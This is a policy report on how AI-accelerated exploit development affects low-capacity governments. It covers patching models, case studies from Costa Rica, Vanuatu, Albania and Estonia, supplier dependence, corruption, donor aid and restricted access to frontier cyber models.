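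When the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 30, attackers find 855 more servers open in the quick government and 282 more in the slow one. The earlier exploit removes most of the benefit of quick patching, whereas most of the slow government's servers were already open on day 30. Exposure, measured in server-days that open servers spend within reach of the exploit, rises from about 500 to 9,100 in the quick government and from about 61,000 to 86,000 in the slow one. The slow government's increase is larger in absolute terms, but it is a rise of 40%, compared with a roughly eighteenfold rise for the quick one.

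Exploiting a flaw on day 1 is now realistic. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic staff, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent patches and asked them to work back to the flaws. Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before the release that carried the fix to users. It also produced eight full Windows exploits at an average of about $2,000 each. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. By October 2026 an open-weight model could do similar work. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned unreleased Firefox fixes into exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

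Attackers with an exploit must still find targets and get the code to run on them. Cheaper labour for those steps affects the slow government more than building exploits faster does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal picks one server at random and earns $1,000 if it is unpatched and nothing if it is patched. If each attempt costs $1,500, neither government is worth attacking, however quickly the exploit is built. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the slow government is worth attacking until day 199 after the patch, and the quick one only until day 23. If the exploit took a month to build, only the slow government would still be worth attacking.

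A spy targeting a particular government is harder to deter, because a single open server may be enough. The expected number of open servers falls below one on day 70 for the quick government and on day 598 for the slow one.

The formula also understates both governments' exposure because it assumes that they eventually patch every server. If the quick government had lost track of 5% of its servers, as Equifax did with its old application, 99 would still be open on day 30 instead of 51, and 50 of those would stay open for good. Such a government would gain more from finding forgotten servers than from patching known ones a little sooner.

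### The adaptation period as a race

Restricting who can use a dangerous capability gives defenders some time, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that such restrictions will become less feasible and less effective over time, so societies must also prepare to live with these capabilities. It compares restriction to cutting carbon emissions and preparation to adapting to a warmer climate, and notes that adaptation usually takes deliberate planning.

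During the adaptation period, a government has to prepare before the capability spreads. It loses some of that time to learning of the capability and deciding what to do. The period lasts roughly as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models, which Epoch AI put at six to seven months in October 2026, close to AISI's July estimate.

If the lag is six months and a government needs two months to find out and decide, it has four months left for the work. The durations below are invented.

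| Task | Months needed | Done with a 6-month lag? | Done with a 12-month lag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take forgotten servers offline | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Test the backups of the main registers | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Renegotiate a hosting contract | 9 | No | Yes |
| Set up overnight monitoring | 18 | No | No |

Doubling the lag would give the government time to finish the contract but not to set up overnight monitoring. Such long projects have to begin before anyone knows which model will make them urgent. They stay useful, though, since overnight monitoring set up because of one model will also help against attacks that use the next.

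AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models. A government without that access has the same months to prepare but can't use those models to scan its systems. It can still do all four jobs in the table, since none of them needs a frontier model.

The race can also end early, because attackers may steal or buy access to a closed model, as some did in the autumn of 2026, instead of waiting for an open-weight equivalent. Developers of open-weight models may also give defenders very little time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it gave access only to selected security partners. Two weeks can help a firm that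 already has access, but it is of almost no use to a government that must hold a meeting before it can act.

A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argued that everyday hacking no longer needs frontier models, because attackers can get much the same automation from a model on their own machine. The adaptation period now matters for the newest abilities, such as building reliable exploits for well-defended software. For ordinary break-ins it ended about a year ago, so a policy that relies on it comes too late to protect a ministry with default passwords.

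### Repair at the source

The best reason for optimism is that software makers can use AI to fix flaws for all their users at once. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic reported that Mozilla then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the strongest evidence so far. It examines the launch of Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early use of Mythos Preview. The main comparison group was Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to them, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had worked only on the American firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half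 times as many in other companies' products. Software from makers outside the programme may therefore have become safer too.

The share of the American firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. It fell because the total number of disclosed flaws grew, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk concludes that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. This is plausible, and the benefit might take longer than a few months to show up as fewer attacks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules.

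Mosk recorded when vendors issued patches, not whether anyone installed them, and installation is the main difficulty for low-capacity states. If a ministry installs 30 patches a month and AI raises the number it needs from 30 to 60, it will be 360 patches behind after a year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates this kind of backlog, but it uses synthetic data to check how its model behaves, not to measure real risk.

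*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers pursuing a flaw can grow for as long as the flaw stays open. In its model, finding and patching flaws are separate bottlenecks, and defenders need enough capacity for both to stay ahead. Repair at the source greatly increases the capacity to find flaws but not the capacity to patch them. It probably makes defenders who patch quickly safer, while leaving the slowest with more known, unpatched flaws than before.

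Security fixes can take a long time to reach phones. *Aftershock* (2026) traced fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of Android, to Google's Pixel phones. It found 397 cases in which a fix reached the Android software late or had not reached it at all. Measuring from public disclosure instead of from the original fix left 188 cases. Most of the delay came between Google's shared version of the kernel and the Pixel. Delays may well be worse on cheaper phones, whose makers often stop issuing updates sooner.

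Figures on patching in poorer countries would show how much of this benefit reaches them. Murphy and Stone's 32% describes British businesses, and there is no good reason to apply it to Malawi. A regulator could cheaply ask mobile operators which phone models connect to their networks and how many of those models still receive security updates. For servers, the large number still running unsupported versions of PHP suggests that many go unpatched for a long time.

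Even if software had no flaws, attackers would still have many ways in. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20% of breaches, used stolen logins in 22% and phishing in 16%. Mandiant's figure for exploited flaws, from a different set of incidents, is 33%.

### Cloud providers and AI in place of staff

A government with three administrators might do better to stop running its own servers. If it moves its email and documents to a cloud service, the provider installs the patches, and Murphy and Stone note that this is far faster than leaving it to customers. In the worked example, the move would turn a slow patcher into a quick one for those systems without any new hires. For a low-capacity state, this is probably the most useful of the optimistic arguments.

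But the provider's patches don't stop a thief who has a valid password, and in Verizon's data attackers get in with stolen logins at least as often as through software flaws. The customer still has to require two-factor authentication and close the accounts of people who have left. A customer loses leverage once it has signed, so Murphy and Stone advise checking a supplier's record of breaches and patching beforehand. Smaller suppliers may be slow to patch. After researchers revealed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, users of firewalls and industrial equipment waited weeks for the makers to rebuild their products, and some makers had gone out of business.

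Dependence on a foreign provider also carries a political risk. In June 2026, a US government directive required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Most email services do not face this risk today, but a government that moves its land registry abroad should still keep a copy at home that it knows how to restore.

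AI could also do some of the work of missing specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that sorting logs, ranking patches and reviewing code do not need a frontier model. In 23 contests described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI defenders patched the flaws 54% of the time and AI attackers gained entry 28% of the time. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM survey in which breaches at organisations that used security AI heavily cost over $2 million less on average. Those organisations may also have had better staff and newer systems, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

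Running their own model is expensive for the smallest states. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to serve it, although smaller models need much less. Reliability is another obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods for checking their quality, while attackers can use whatever works. Failures can also do more harm to defenders, since a hospital whose own agent crashes its server may lose a patient, while a criminal whose agent does so loses only a target.

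Equifax's failure suggests that AI can help find weaknesses but can't replace the people who must act on them. A program that listed every machine would probably have found the forgotten application. But Equifax already knew from its audit that it needed such a list, and its managers had let the deadline pass. A ministry could likewise use AI to get an excellent report on its weaknesses every day and still need someone with the authority to switch a server off.

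### Whether less digitised states have less to lose

A state that keeps many of its records on paper gives attackers fewer targets, and its clerks can keep working when computers fail. Slayton's account of physical sabotage partly supports this, since attackers find it much harder to damage machinery than to copy files, and harder still where people run it by hand.

The advantage of having fewer computers is limited. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender can eventually find all the flaws in a small enough system, but a ministry with 20 computers runs the same Windows, with the same flaws, as one with 20,000. In the patching example, cutting the slow government's servers from 1,000 to 100 only moves the day when it can expect to have none open from day 598 to day 399.

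Small states also tend to put a great deal into a few systems. The North African authority that Russian hackers entered held both identity records and company registry data. A small team can list and watch so few systems, but losing any one of them could be a national emergency. Fraud by persuasion doesn't depend on government computers, only on phones and mobile payments, which people in many countries with paper land registers already use every day.

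## Case studies of countries that relied on outside help

In 2022, cyberattacks shut down large parts of the governments of Costa Rica, Vanuatu and Albania. These attacks were not AI-enabled, because they came before AI systems could do much of a break-in. They are still relevant because the attackers used ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. AI agents now find and exploit these weaknesses far more cheaply, but recovery has changed much less.

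### Costa Rica

Costa Rica had prepared more than many countries of its size. Its science and technology ministry, MICITT, housed a national CERT, CSIRT-CR, and had partnerships with Cisco and Microsoft. The country also had cybersecurity agreements with Spain and Israel. ITU's cybersecurity index at the time ranked it 76th of 182 countries, according to *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023).

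Everyday protection was much weaker. *Ransomware en Costa Rica* (Carrillo-Espinoza, 2026) examines attacks on the social security fund, the transport ministry and the state oil company. None of the three had divided its network into sections or kept backups that an intruder could not reach or alter. In the two cases where the way in is known, the attackers used phishing or a remote-login service that anyone on the internet could reach, and they used no zero-days. The oil company never disclosed how its attackers got in. According to Q Costa Rica, a security specialist who helped with the recovery said that some public bodies had nobody working on cybersecurity.

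The Conti ransomware group, which analysts believe is based in Russia, entered government systems on 11 April 2022. It encrypted the Finance Ministry's data and disabled the online tax service and the customs system. The ministry struggled with the attack for days before MICITT and the national CERT learned of it on 17 April, from a dark web post in which Conti claimed to have broken in.

Four days later the government ordered ministries and other central bodies to follow MICITT's technical instructions and report every incident to CSIRT-CR. It only urged decentralised institutions, including the social security fund that runs the public hospitals, to do the same. On 31 May a second group, Hive, entered the fund's systems with passwords stolen earlier. Local reports put the damage at 10,400 computers and 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. Jorge Mora Flores, who was MICITT's director of digital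 governance when the attacks began, told Lostri and Wood that the change of president on 8 May had broken the continuity of the response teams and given the criminals an opening. That explanation is plausible, but his own term ended with the handover.

Help came quickly because the agreements already existed. Spain donated 100,000 licences for a tool that blocks ransomware and sent specialists from its national response team. Israel shared intelligence, and Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools. The United States sent a team of experts at once, according to The Record, and offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. By early May the ransomware had stopped spreading between agencies, but this help did not prevent Hive's attack three weeks later.

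The online services of the Finance Ministry and the social security fund stayed down for more than two months. AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus* describes unpaid government staff, halted trade and thousands of cancelled medical appointments. Eight months after the first attack, the government had still not restored everything. In January 2023, another attack encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023).

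By June 2022, the government had spent more than $24 million on the response, about $18 million of it from the social security fund's own budget. Estimates of the wider economic loss vary widely. Carrillo-Espinoza puts the total for the Conti campaign at more than $125 million, but Lostri and Wood give the same sum for trade losses in 48 hours. AS/COA's figure of roughly $30 million a day would come to about $1.8 billion over two months. Of these figures, a finance ministry elsewhere could safely use only the direct spending for planning.

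Costa Rica refused to pay Conti, which first asked for $10 million and later $20 million. Foreign governments then paid for much of what the country built.

| Donor | Announced | What it pays for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2023 | $25 million, mainly for a national security operations centre, plus training, equipment and software licences | MICITT |
| US Southern Command | August 2023 | $9.8 million over three years for a second operations centre, due by 2026 | Ministry of Public Security |
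| European Union, with Spanish support | March 2026 | Equipment for a cyber-intelligence laboratory and a forensic laboratory | MICITT, the judicial police and the intelligence service |

The figures come from Axios, U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) and FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026). FIAP is the Spanish public foundation that runs the EU project.

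According to *Memoria 2025-2026*, the annual report of Costa Rica's science and technology ministry (MICITT), the country's cybersecurity directorate became permanent in 2025 with 21 people and helped end the state of emergency. Moving from emergency measures to a permanent team took about three years and a good deal of foreign money.

The directorate is still small for its job. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave. Keeping two on duty would take ten of its 21 people, leaving 11 for everything else, including prevention across the public sector.

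### Vanuatu and Albania

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 315,000 people, started with much less, ranking 152nd of 182 countries in ITU's index. It had still moved many services online, because paying a tax bill in person could mean a long trip between islands.

Vanuatu's government network failed on 6 November 2022, probably after phishing messages to the Ministry of Finance. By some accounts the trouble had begun a week earlier and staff had blamed the weather. Email, internet phone calls, shared files and government websites stopped working. Peacock (2024), in *Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity*, calls the incident a ransomware attack, but Lostri and Wood found no official confirmation of that, and the government said very little in public.

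Australia, Vanuatu's existing partner on cybersecurity, sent specialists who helped rebuild the network. On 30 November, 24 days after the failure, Vanuatu's prime minister said that 70% of the servers were working again. This looks faster than Costa Rica's recovery, but Vanuatu's network was far smaller, and the two governments measured progress differently. Some losses were permanent, including five months of court data, according to Peacock. Lostri and Wood give no figure for the cost. The main development afterwards was a security agreement with Australia covering training, information-sharing and joint responses to serious incidents.

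In the meantime, officials worked on paper and by phone, and opened free Gmail accounts to keep in touch. This was a sensible improvisation, but it left official correspondence in a foreign company's accounts, which the government did not control. A ministry could prepare cheaply by opening reserve accounts in advance and printing a list of who uses them.

Albania's case is less well documented. In July 2022 the government had to shut down its computer systems after an attack through Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing files. Peacock reports that understaffed IT teams had run an unpatched copy on the government's own servers for years, although Microsoft had released the patch two years earlier. The government has not explained how it missed the patch. Albania then broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry, according to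 CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. Such steps may deter later attacks, but they don't help a government restore its systems.

### When many countries need help at once

Lostri and Wood conclude that Costa Rica and Vanuatu would have suffered more without foreign help, which is very likely true, especially for Vanuatu. But few other governments were asking for the same help when these attacks happened, and AI could change that by letting one group attack many countries in the same week.

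In a hypothetical example, a donor has two response teams, and each emergency occupies one team for two months. The donor can handle 12 emergencies a year if they arrive evenly. If eight countries call in the same month, two get help immediately and the last two wait six months. The donor's own ministries may also be under attack, and the donor would surely help them first.

To address this, a country can shorten its own emergency, so that it needs a foreign team for less time or can wait longer for one. Signing more agreements with the same few donors won't solve the problem. In Costa Rica, offline backups would probably have helped most, because the attackers had also encrypted the systems that the three bodies in Carrillo-Espinoza's study relied on for recovery.

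AI also leaves less time for warnings. Conti was inside government systems for six days before MICITT knew. Hive attacked the social security fund another six weeks later, which was enough time for the fund to change every password. In the cloud attack that Anthropic described in September 2026, the criminals needed about three hours.

### Estonia's longer path

Estonia is the usual example of a small state that built its own defences. In 2007 attackers flooded government, bank and news websites with traffic until they became unreachable. The EU's Joint Research Centre's *Insights from the exploratory research activity on regions* calls Estonia the first state to face a coordinated attack on that scale. Estonia has since combined its civilian and military cyber work under a policy of "total defence", and it hosts NATO's cyber defence centre.

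Estonia already had a national response team before the 2007 attack. e-Estonia's *Trust and the resilience in Estonia's digital society* marks the team's 20th anniversary in 2026. The country is still developing a national cyber operations centre, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The ministry's perspective*. Estonia is also a high-income member of the EU and NATO, with more money and closer allies than most low-capacity states, so its experience is little evidence of how quickly a country like Malawi could do the same.

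Estonia's newer ideas are easier to copy. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine for countries that face more attackers than they can match. The ten specialists who wrote it come from government, business and academia, and include the head of Estonia's national cyber security centre. The lead author works for Nortal, a software company with public-sector customers, so some of them could gain if governments took the advice. The paper's recommendations are not Estonian law.

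The first recommendation is to choose a "minimum viable state", the few functions whose loss would threaten lives, public order, payments or constitutional government within minutes or hours. A service qualifies only if there is no acceptable way to run it in a reduced form, however politically important it is. Parliament should cap the list, and each function on it needs a fallback that staff have used.

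The doctrine also sorts other services by how long a country can do without them. Its time limits look very demanding in light of the attacks of 2022.

| Service | Longest tolerable outage under the doctrine | What happened in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone lines | Minutes | Vanuatu had only partly restored them after 24 days |
| Court registers | Minutes | Vanuatu lost five months of court data |
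| Taxes and customs | Hours to days | Costa Rica's Finance Ministry had no online services for more than two months |

Few low-capacity states could meet these limits with computers alone, but the doctrine allows paper as a fallback. A police station with a printed list of mobile numbers can take emergency calls within minutes. Drawing up the list of functions requires no AI expertise, but it requires a cabinet willing to tell some ministers that their systems have lower priority.

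The second idea is a hardened core, in which a country puts its best protection into a few shared services that other systems rely on, mainly digital identity, electronic signatures and the official registers. This requires fewer specialists, who are scarce, but gives attackers a more valuable target. Raieste and colleagues therefore want more than one way of providing each service, and a second location for the most important registers, possibly in a friendly country under a treaty.

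In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 cards. The country kept working because people had another way to prove their identity. This tested the backup better than a drill would have, although the flaw was an accident and nobody was attacking at the time. Huismans, Lucas and colleagues at RAND warn in *Small State, Digital Giant* (2026) that Estonia's reliance on digital systems creates new vulnerabilities.

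The third idea is to give defenders legal authority before an attack happens. Raieste and colleagues argue that defenders now have hours rather than weeks, which is too little time to pass a decree. They want a law that lets defenders act at once, inside the country and under conditions set beforehand, with courts reviewing the decision afterwards. A regulator should also be able to suspend an unsafe system, as an aviation authority can ground aircraft. A government may not need a new law if a contract with the operator can give it the same power.

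Costa Rica's experience shows what such a law could add. The government took four days to issue an order and then could not, or did not, bind the social security fund, which Hive attacked next. A standing law might have let MICITT require the fund to reset its passwords in April. Someone would still have had to reset them, but the law would have made clear who had the authority to require it.

The same emergency power over networks is dangerous where courts are weak. Mali's intelligence service, which had a surveillance platform built without a warrant check, could use it to cut off critics. A narrow law would allow only disconnecting machines or changing passwords, not reading messages, and would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

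Estonia is one of the most digitally capable small states in the world, yet the Estonian group lists testing new AI systems for misuse among the skills that no single country can sustain. It recommends that allies pool these skills.

### Foreign networks and cloud services

Governments that ask for outside help in an emergency also depend on foreign suppliers every day. Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G mobile networks and leads the expansion of 5G in about 30 markets there, according to Gorsky. ZTE, another Chinese company, is especially important in Ethiopia. Many e-government platforms and some national security communications also run on Chinese systems.

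Governments had good reasons to choose these suppliers, which offered competitive equipment, built quickly and arranged financing that Western companies would not match. The American Security Council Foundation's *China Could Use Huawei Cloud to Blackmail Global Economies* cites a finding by CSIS, an American think tank, that the lender was Chinese in nearly every Huawei cloud or data-centre deal where the lender was known. This fits Gorsky's explanation, but the finding leaves out deals whose financing CSIS could not trace, and the foundation is an advocacy group with strong views on China.

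The United States has pressed governments to keep Huawei out of 5G. *Huawei or the US way?* (van der Westhuizen, 2024) reports that most developing countries resisted, and examines why Brazil and South Africa did not treat the issue as a security threat. A ministry that can't afford a second network may reasonably worry more about having no coverage than about espionage.

The 70% matters for defence mainly because operators need the manufacturer to supply patches, explain strange behaviour and replace broken parts. If sanctions or a dispute between governments interrupt that support, the equipment keeps running but becomes steadily less secure. The figure measures who built the networks, not who operates them today or how many flaws they contain.

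Gorsky adds that AI has made this dependence riskier because Chinese suppliers cannot use the strongest American cyber models. Flaws in their equipment may therefore go unfixed longer than flaws in equipment from suppliers such as Cisco. The argument is reasonable but probably too strong, because Chinese developers now make models that are nearly as good at finding flaws, and nothing prevents Huawei from using them on its own products.

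American suppliers bring a similar risk, as the sudden withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 showed. Donors can also attach a preference for certain suppliers to their aid. When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited Costa Rica in February 2025, he pledged support for 5G networks as well as cybersecurity (Ching, 2025, *Rubio pledges US support for Costa Rica's fight against cyberattacks, drug trafficking*).

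Relying on outside help can still be the safer choice. Albania's staff had to patch its copy of SharePoint, whereas Microsoft maintains the cloud version. Albania would have depended on Microsoft either way, so the important difference was who did the maintenance.

Raieste and colleagues suggest a simple register for managing these risks. For each vital function, it would record what the function depends on, who supplies it, where the supplier is based and what the country would use if the supply stopped. One official could start it with a spreadsheet and the existing contracts. It is harder to get audit and exit rights into the next contract, particularly when the supplier's government is also the lender.

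### What corruption adds

Peacock, who spent 13 years overseeing IT projects in four post-Soviet countries, argues that corrupt procurement leaves networks unpatched. Software suits bribery because an auditor who checks quantity, delivery and price won't notice a fake licence. A supplier can deliver a pirated copy, charge the full price and split nearly all of the money with the buyer.

Pirated software rarely gets updates, so a ministry that runs it doesn't benefit when the maker fixes flaws faster. Peacock adds that a manager who bought pirated software has a reason to avoid its maker, and may prefer to pay a ransom quietly rather than invite an investigation.

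Pakistan's federal tax authority used $80 million from a World Bank loan to replace outdated equipment at its data centre in Karachi. In January 2020 a US official publicly accused it of running pirated American software there. The new equipment did not prevent a breach in August 2021, when criminals got into more than 1,500 computers at the centre, reportedly with help from a pirated and unsupported copy of Microsoft's Hyper-V. Data from the centre went on sale on a Russian dark web site. The authority has never named the supplier or said whether it paid a ransom.

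It is unclear how common this is. Peacock cites industry figures that put the share of unlicensed software in the Middle East and Africa at 56%, and a study of eleven developing countries that found malware in 61% of pirated samples. The software industry has an interest in high estimates, and neither figure is specific to government systems. Peacock also defines the "Global South" as every country outside the top 60 in an index of perceived corruption, so a high rate of attacks across that group could be due to corruption, poverty or something else.

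Peacock's evidence on policy is more useful. Of 23 national cybersecurity strategies from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, none contained the words "corruption" or "pirated software". A study of eleven African countries found that anti-corruption measures reduced software piracy more than higher incomes or bigger budgets did. Peacock also credits Ukraine's transparent procurement platform with helping the country withstand the attacks of 2022 better than those of 2017. But Ukraine had changed in many other ways by then and had years of practice against Russian hackers, so the platform's contribution is hard to isolate.

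Donors could act on this without waiting for better studies. Before making the final payment on any IT project, they could ask the software's maker to confirm that the licences are genuine and the systems are receiving updates. The check would take a few emails, and in Karachi it would probably have exposed the problem before criminals exploited it.

### What donors provide and what they have cut

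ITU offers the broadest help, much of it to countries with few resources. In 2025 it assessed national response teams in 11 countries, including Mali, Nauru and Zambia, and was setting up or improving teams in six. Its Cyber for Good project gave 32 least developed countries and six small island states training, fellowships and access to security tools. More than 65 countries joined its four regional drills. Nine workshops, including one in Vanuatu, trained around 400 professionals.

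The World Bank's money goes mostly into building networks. Peacock counts more than $1.2 billion in loans for broadband in Africa, the South Pacific and the Caribbean. Bilateral aid is more concentrated. The $25 million for Costa Rica went to a middle-income country of about five million people, after an attack that made international news. A poorer state is unlikely to attract the same attention if someone copies its identity records without disrupting anything.

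Countries also help one another. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) describes Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which police from 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million between June and August 2025. The article proposes a regular African exercise in which police, response teams, banks and phone companies would respond to a simulated attack on a power grid or a mobile-money service. This would suit states that can't afford their own cyber range, and participants would know each other before a real emergency.

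Foreign aid has shrunk. The United States froze most of its aid in January 2025 and closed its development agency, USAID, that July. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. In January 2026 the United States said it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where donors and recipients coordinate cybersecurity support. Cybersecurity projects often sit inside larger programmes for policing, telecoms or government reform, so general aid totals don't show how much of the loss fell on them.

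Costa Rica seems to have kept its American support. Rubio made his pledge about two weeks after the freeze, and MICITT reports that the American project supplied ministries and essential services with security tools and training. But Costa Rica is a close partner of the United States, so its experience is a poor guide to what happened elsewhere. MICITT lists securing stable funding and specialised staff among its challenges for the coming years. Some of the American money bought software licences, which governments normally have to renew.

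### Whether the programmes work

Most of the published evidence counts what donors delivered, such as workshops held and people trained. These counts don't show whether a trained team now notices intruders sooner. Attack totals are no better as evidence. Rubio cited 110 million cyberattacks a year on Costa Rica, or about three and a half every second. Most of those must be automated probes that failed, so a rise or fall in the total would reveal little about the country's defences.

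Costa Rica's record is mixed but encouraging. Foreign help in April 2022 did not stop the attacks of May 2022 and January 2023, though lasting defences take longer than that to build. MICITT says the new directorate has cut the time it takes to detect and contain attacks, but its account gives no figures. It also points out that the latest IDB and OAS report places Costa Rica among the five most mature countries, but that ranking does not measure how many attacks were stopped.

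Carrillo-Espinoza reports that the ransomware incidents CSIRT-CR handled rose by 38% between 2019 and 2024. This doesn't show that the aid failed, because the April 2022 order required central bodies to report incidents, so the count would probably have risen even if attacks had not. Carrillo-Espinoza also cites a 2023 report for the figure, and that report can't have covered 2024.

Donors could learn more at little cost. ITU's Her CyberTracks programme, which trains women in cybersecurity, had 1,002 applicants in 2025 and accepted 245. If ITU chose among the qualified applicants by lottery, it could compare the two groups a year later to see whether the training had changed their skills or jobs. A programme that can set up only a few response teams each year could draw lots for the order and use the countries still waiting as a comparison.

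The most useful measure of a national team is how quickly it detects an intrusion and recovers from it. Costa Rica already has a baseline, since MICITT learned of Conti's intrusion six days after it began. Testers could break into a ministry's network every year with permission, as CISA's staff did in the United States, and record how many hours staff take to notice, how many more they take to disconnect the affected machines, and how long they need to restore one important service from backup. A donor could pay for the test as part of every grant and publish the average across countries, so that no government had to reveal its own weaknesses.

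## Who has had access to restricted cyber models

When the Conti group attacked Costa Rica, Cisco and Microsoft could send their tools at once because nobody restricted who could use them. Since April 2026, developers have reserved some of their strongest AI models for organisations they have vetted. These models are good at finding security flaws before attackers do, and a government that can't use them depends on others to fix those flaws.

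### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic announced its restricted-access programme on 7 April 2026. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

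Once the free credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A search that read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $375. Most governments could afford that, so price did not keep them out.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations that met security requirements and maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

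A system that serves only Costa Rica's five million people could not reach that number, even if losing the system would hurt them badly. The test makes sense for repairing shared software, since Costa Rican ministries run many of the same programs as American banks, but it leaves out the payroll systems and land registries that only one small country uses. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, but in June about 200 organisations had them.

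### Members from poorer countries

Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists 14 countries given by a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

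India is the only one of these countries that is not high-income. In July the World Bank still classed it as lower-middle-income, with an income of $2,760 per person, the Free Press Journal reported. Fewer than ten members were Indian, and they came from both government and business, according to sources quoted by the Asia Insurance Post. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) notes that India belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Alliance membership was therefore not a strict condition.

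India's place is weak evidence about the prospects of low-capacity states, because India is in the top tier of ITU's index and many of its systems serve more than 100 million people. Even so, it had no known member in April, when its national response team told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours of release, as ThePrint reported.

The published list includes no low-income or African countries. It may be incomplete, because it is shorter than Anthropic's count of "more than 15", although the United States and Britain could account for the difference. Organisations elsewhere may also have joined since October, when Anthropic began taking applications.

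### Applying since October

On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include the newest Mythos models. The table follows the December rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
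| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

The lowest tier covers most of what a national CERT does. A government team that applies has to prove its identity, describe its work, use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it also needs phishing-resistant login methods. A CERT should be taking most of these precautions anyway, so a fairly small team can manage the application.

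But approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A national CERT that wanted to scan another ministry's code would probably need separate approval to work for others. The ministry would then receive finished reports but could not use the model itself.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists the legal environment of the applicant's country among the possible reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone might divert the model or compel a member to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A CERT inside an intelligence service could therefore be refused where one inside a science ministry, like Costa Rica's, would be accepted. Such caution is reasonable, as the surveillance platform in Mali shows, but it could leave a country's only defenders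 without access.

### Schemes from OpenAI, Google and Z.ai

In June, OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations through a formal application process for access to less restricted models, while Anthropic had no date for a similar scheme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Large companies with offices in Washington and San Francisco are much better placed to compete in this way than a ministry in Lilongwe.

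OpenAI was also quicker to open talks with the European Union. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, a news article from May, reports that the European Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer to engage on its cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but said those talks were at a different stage.

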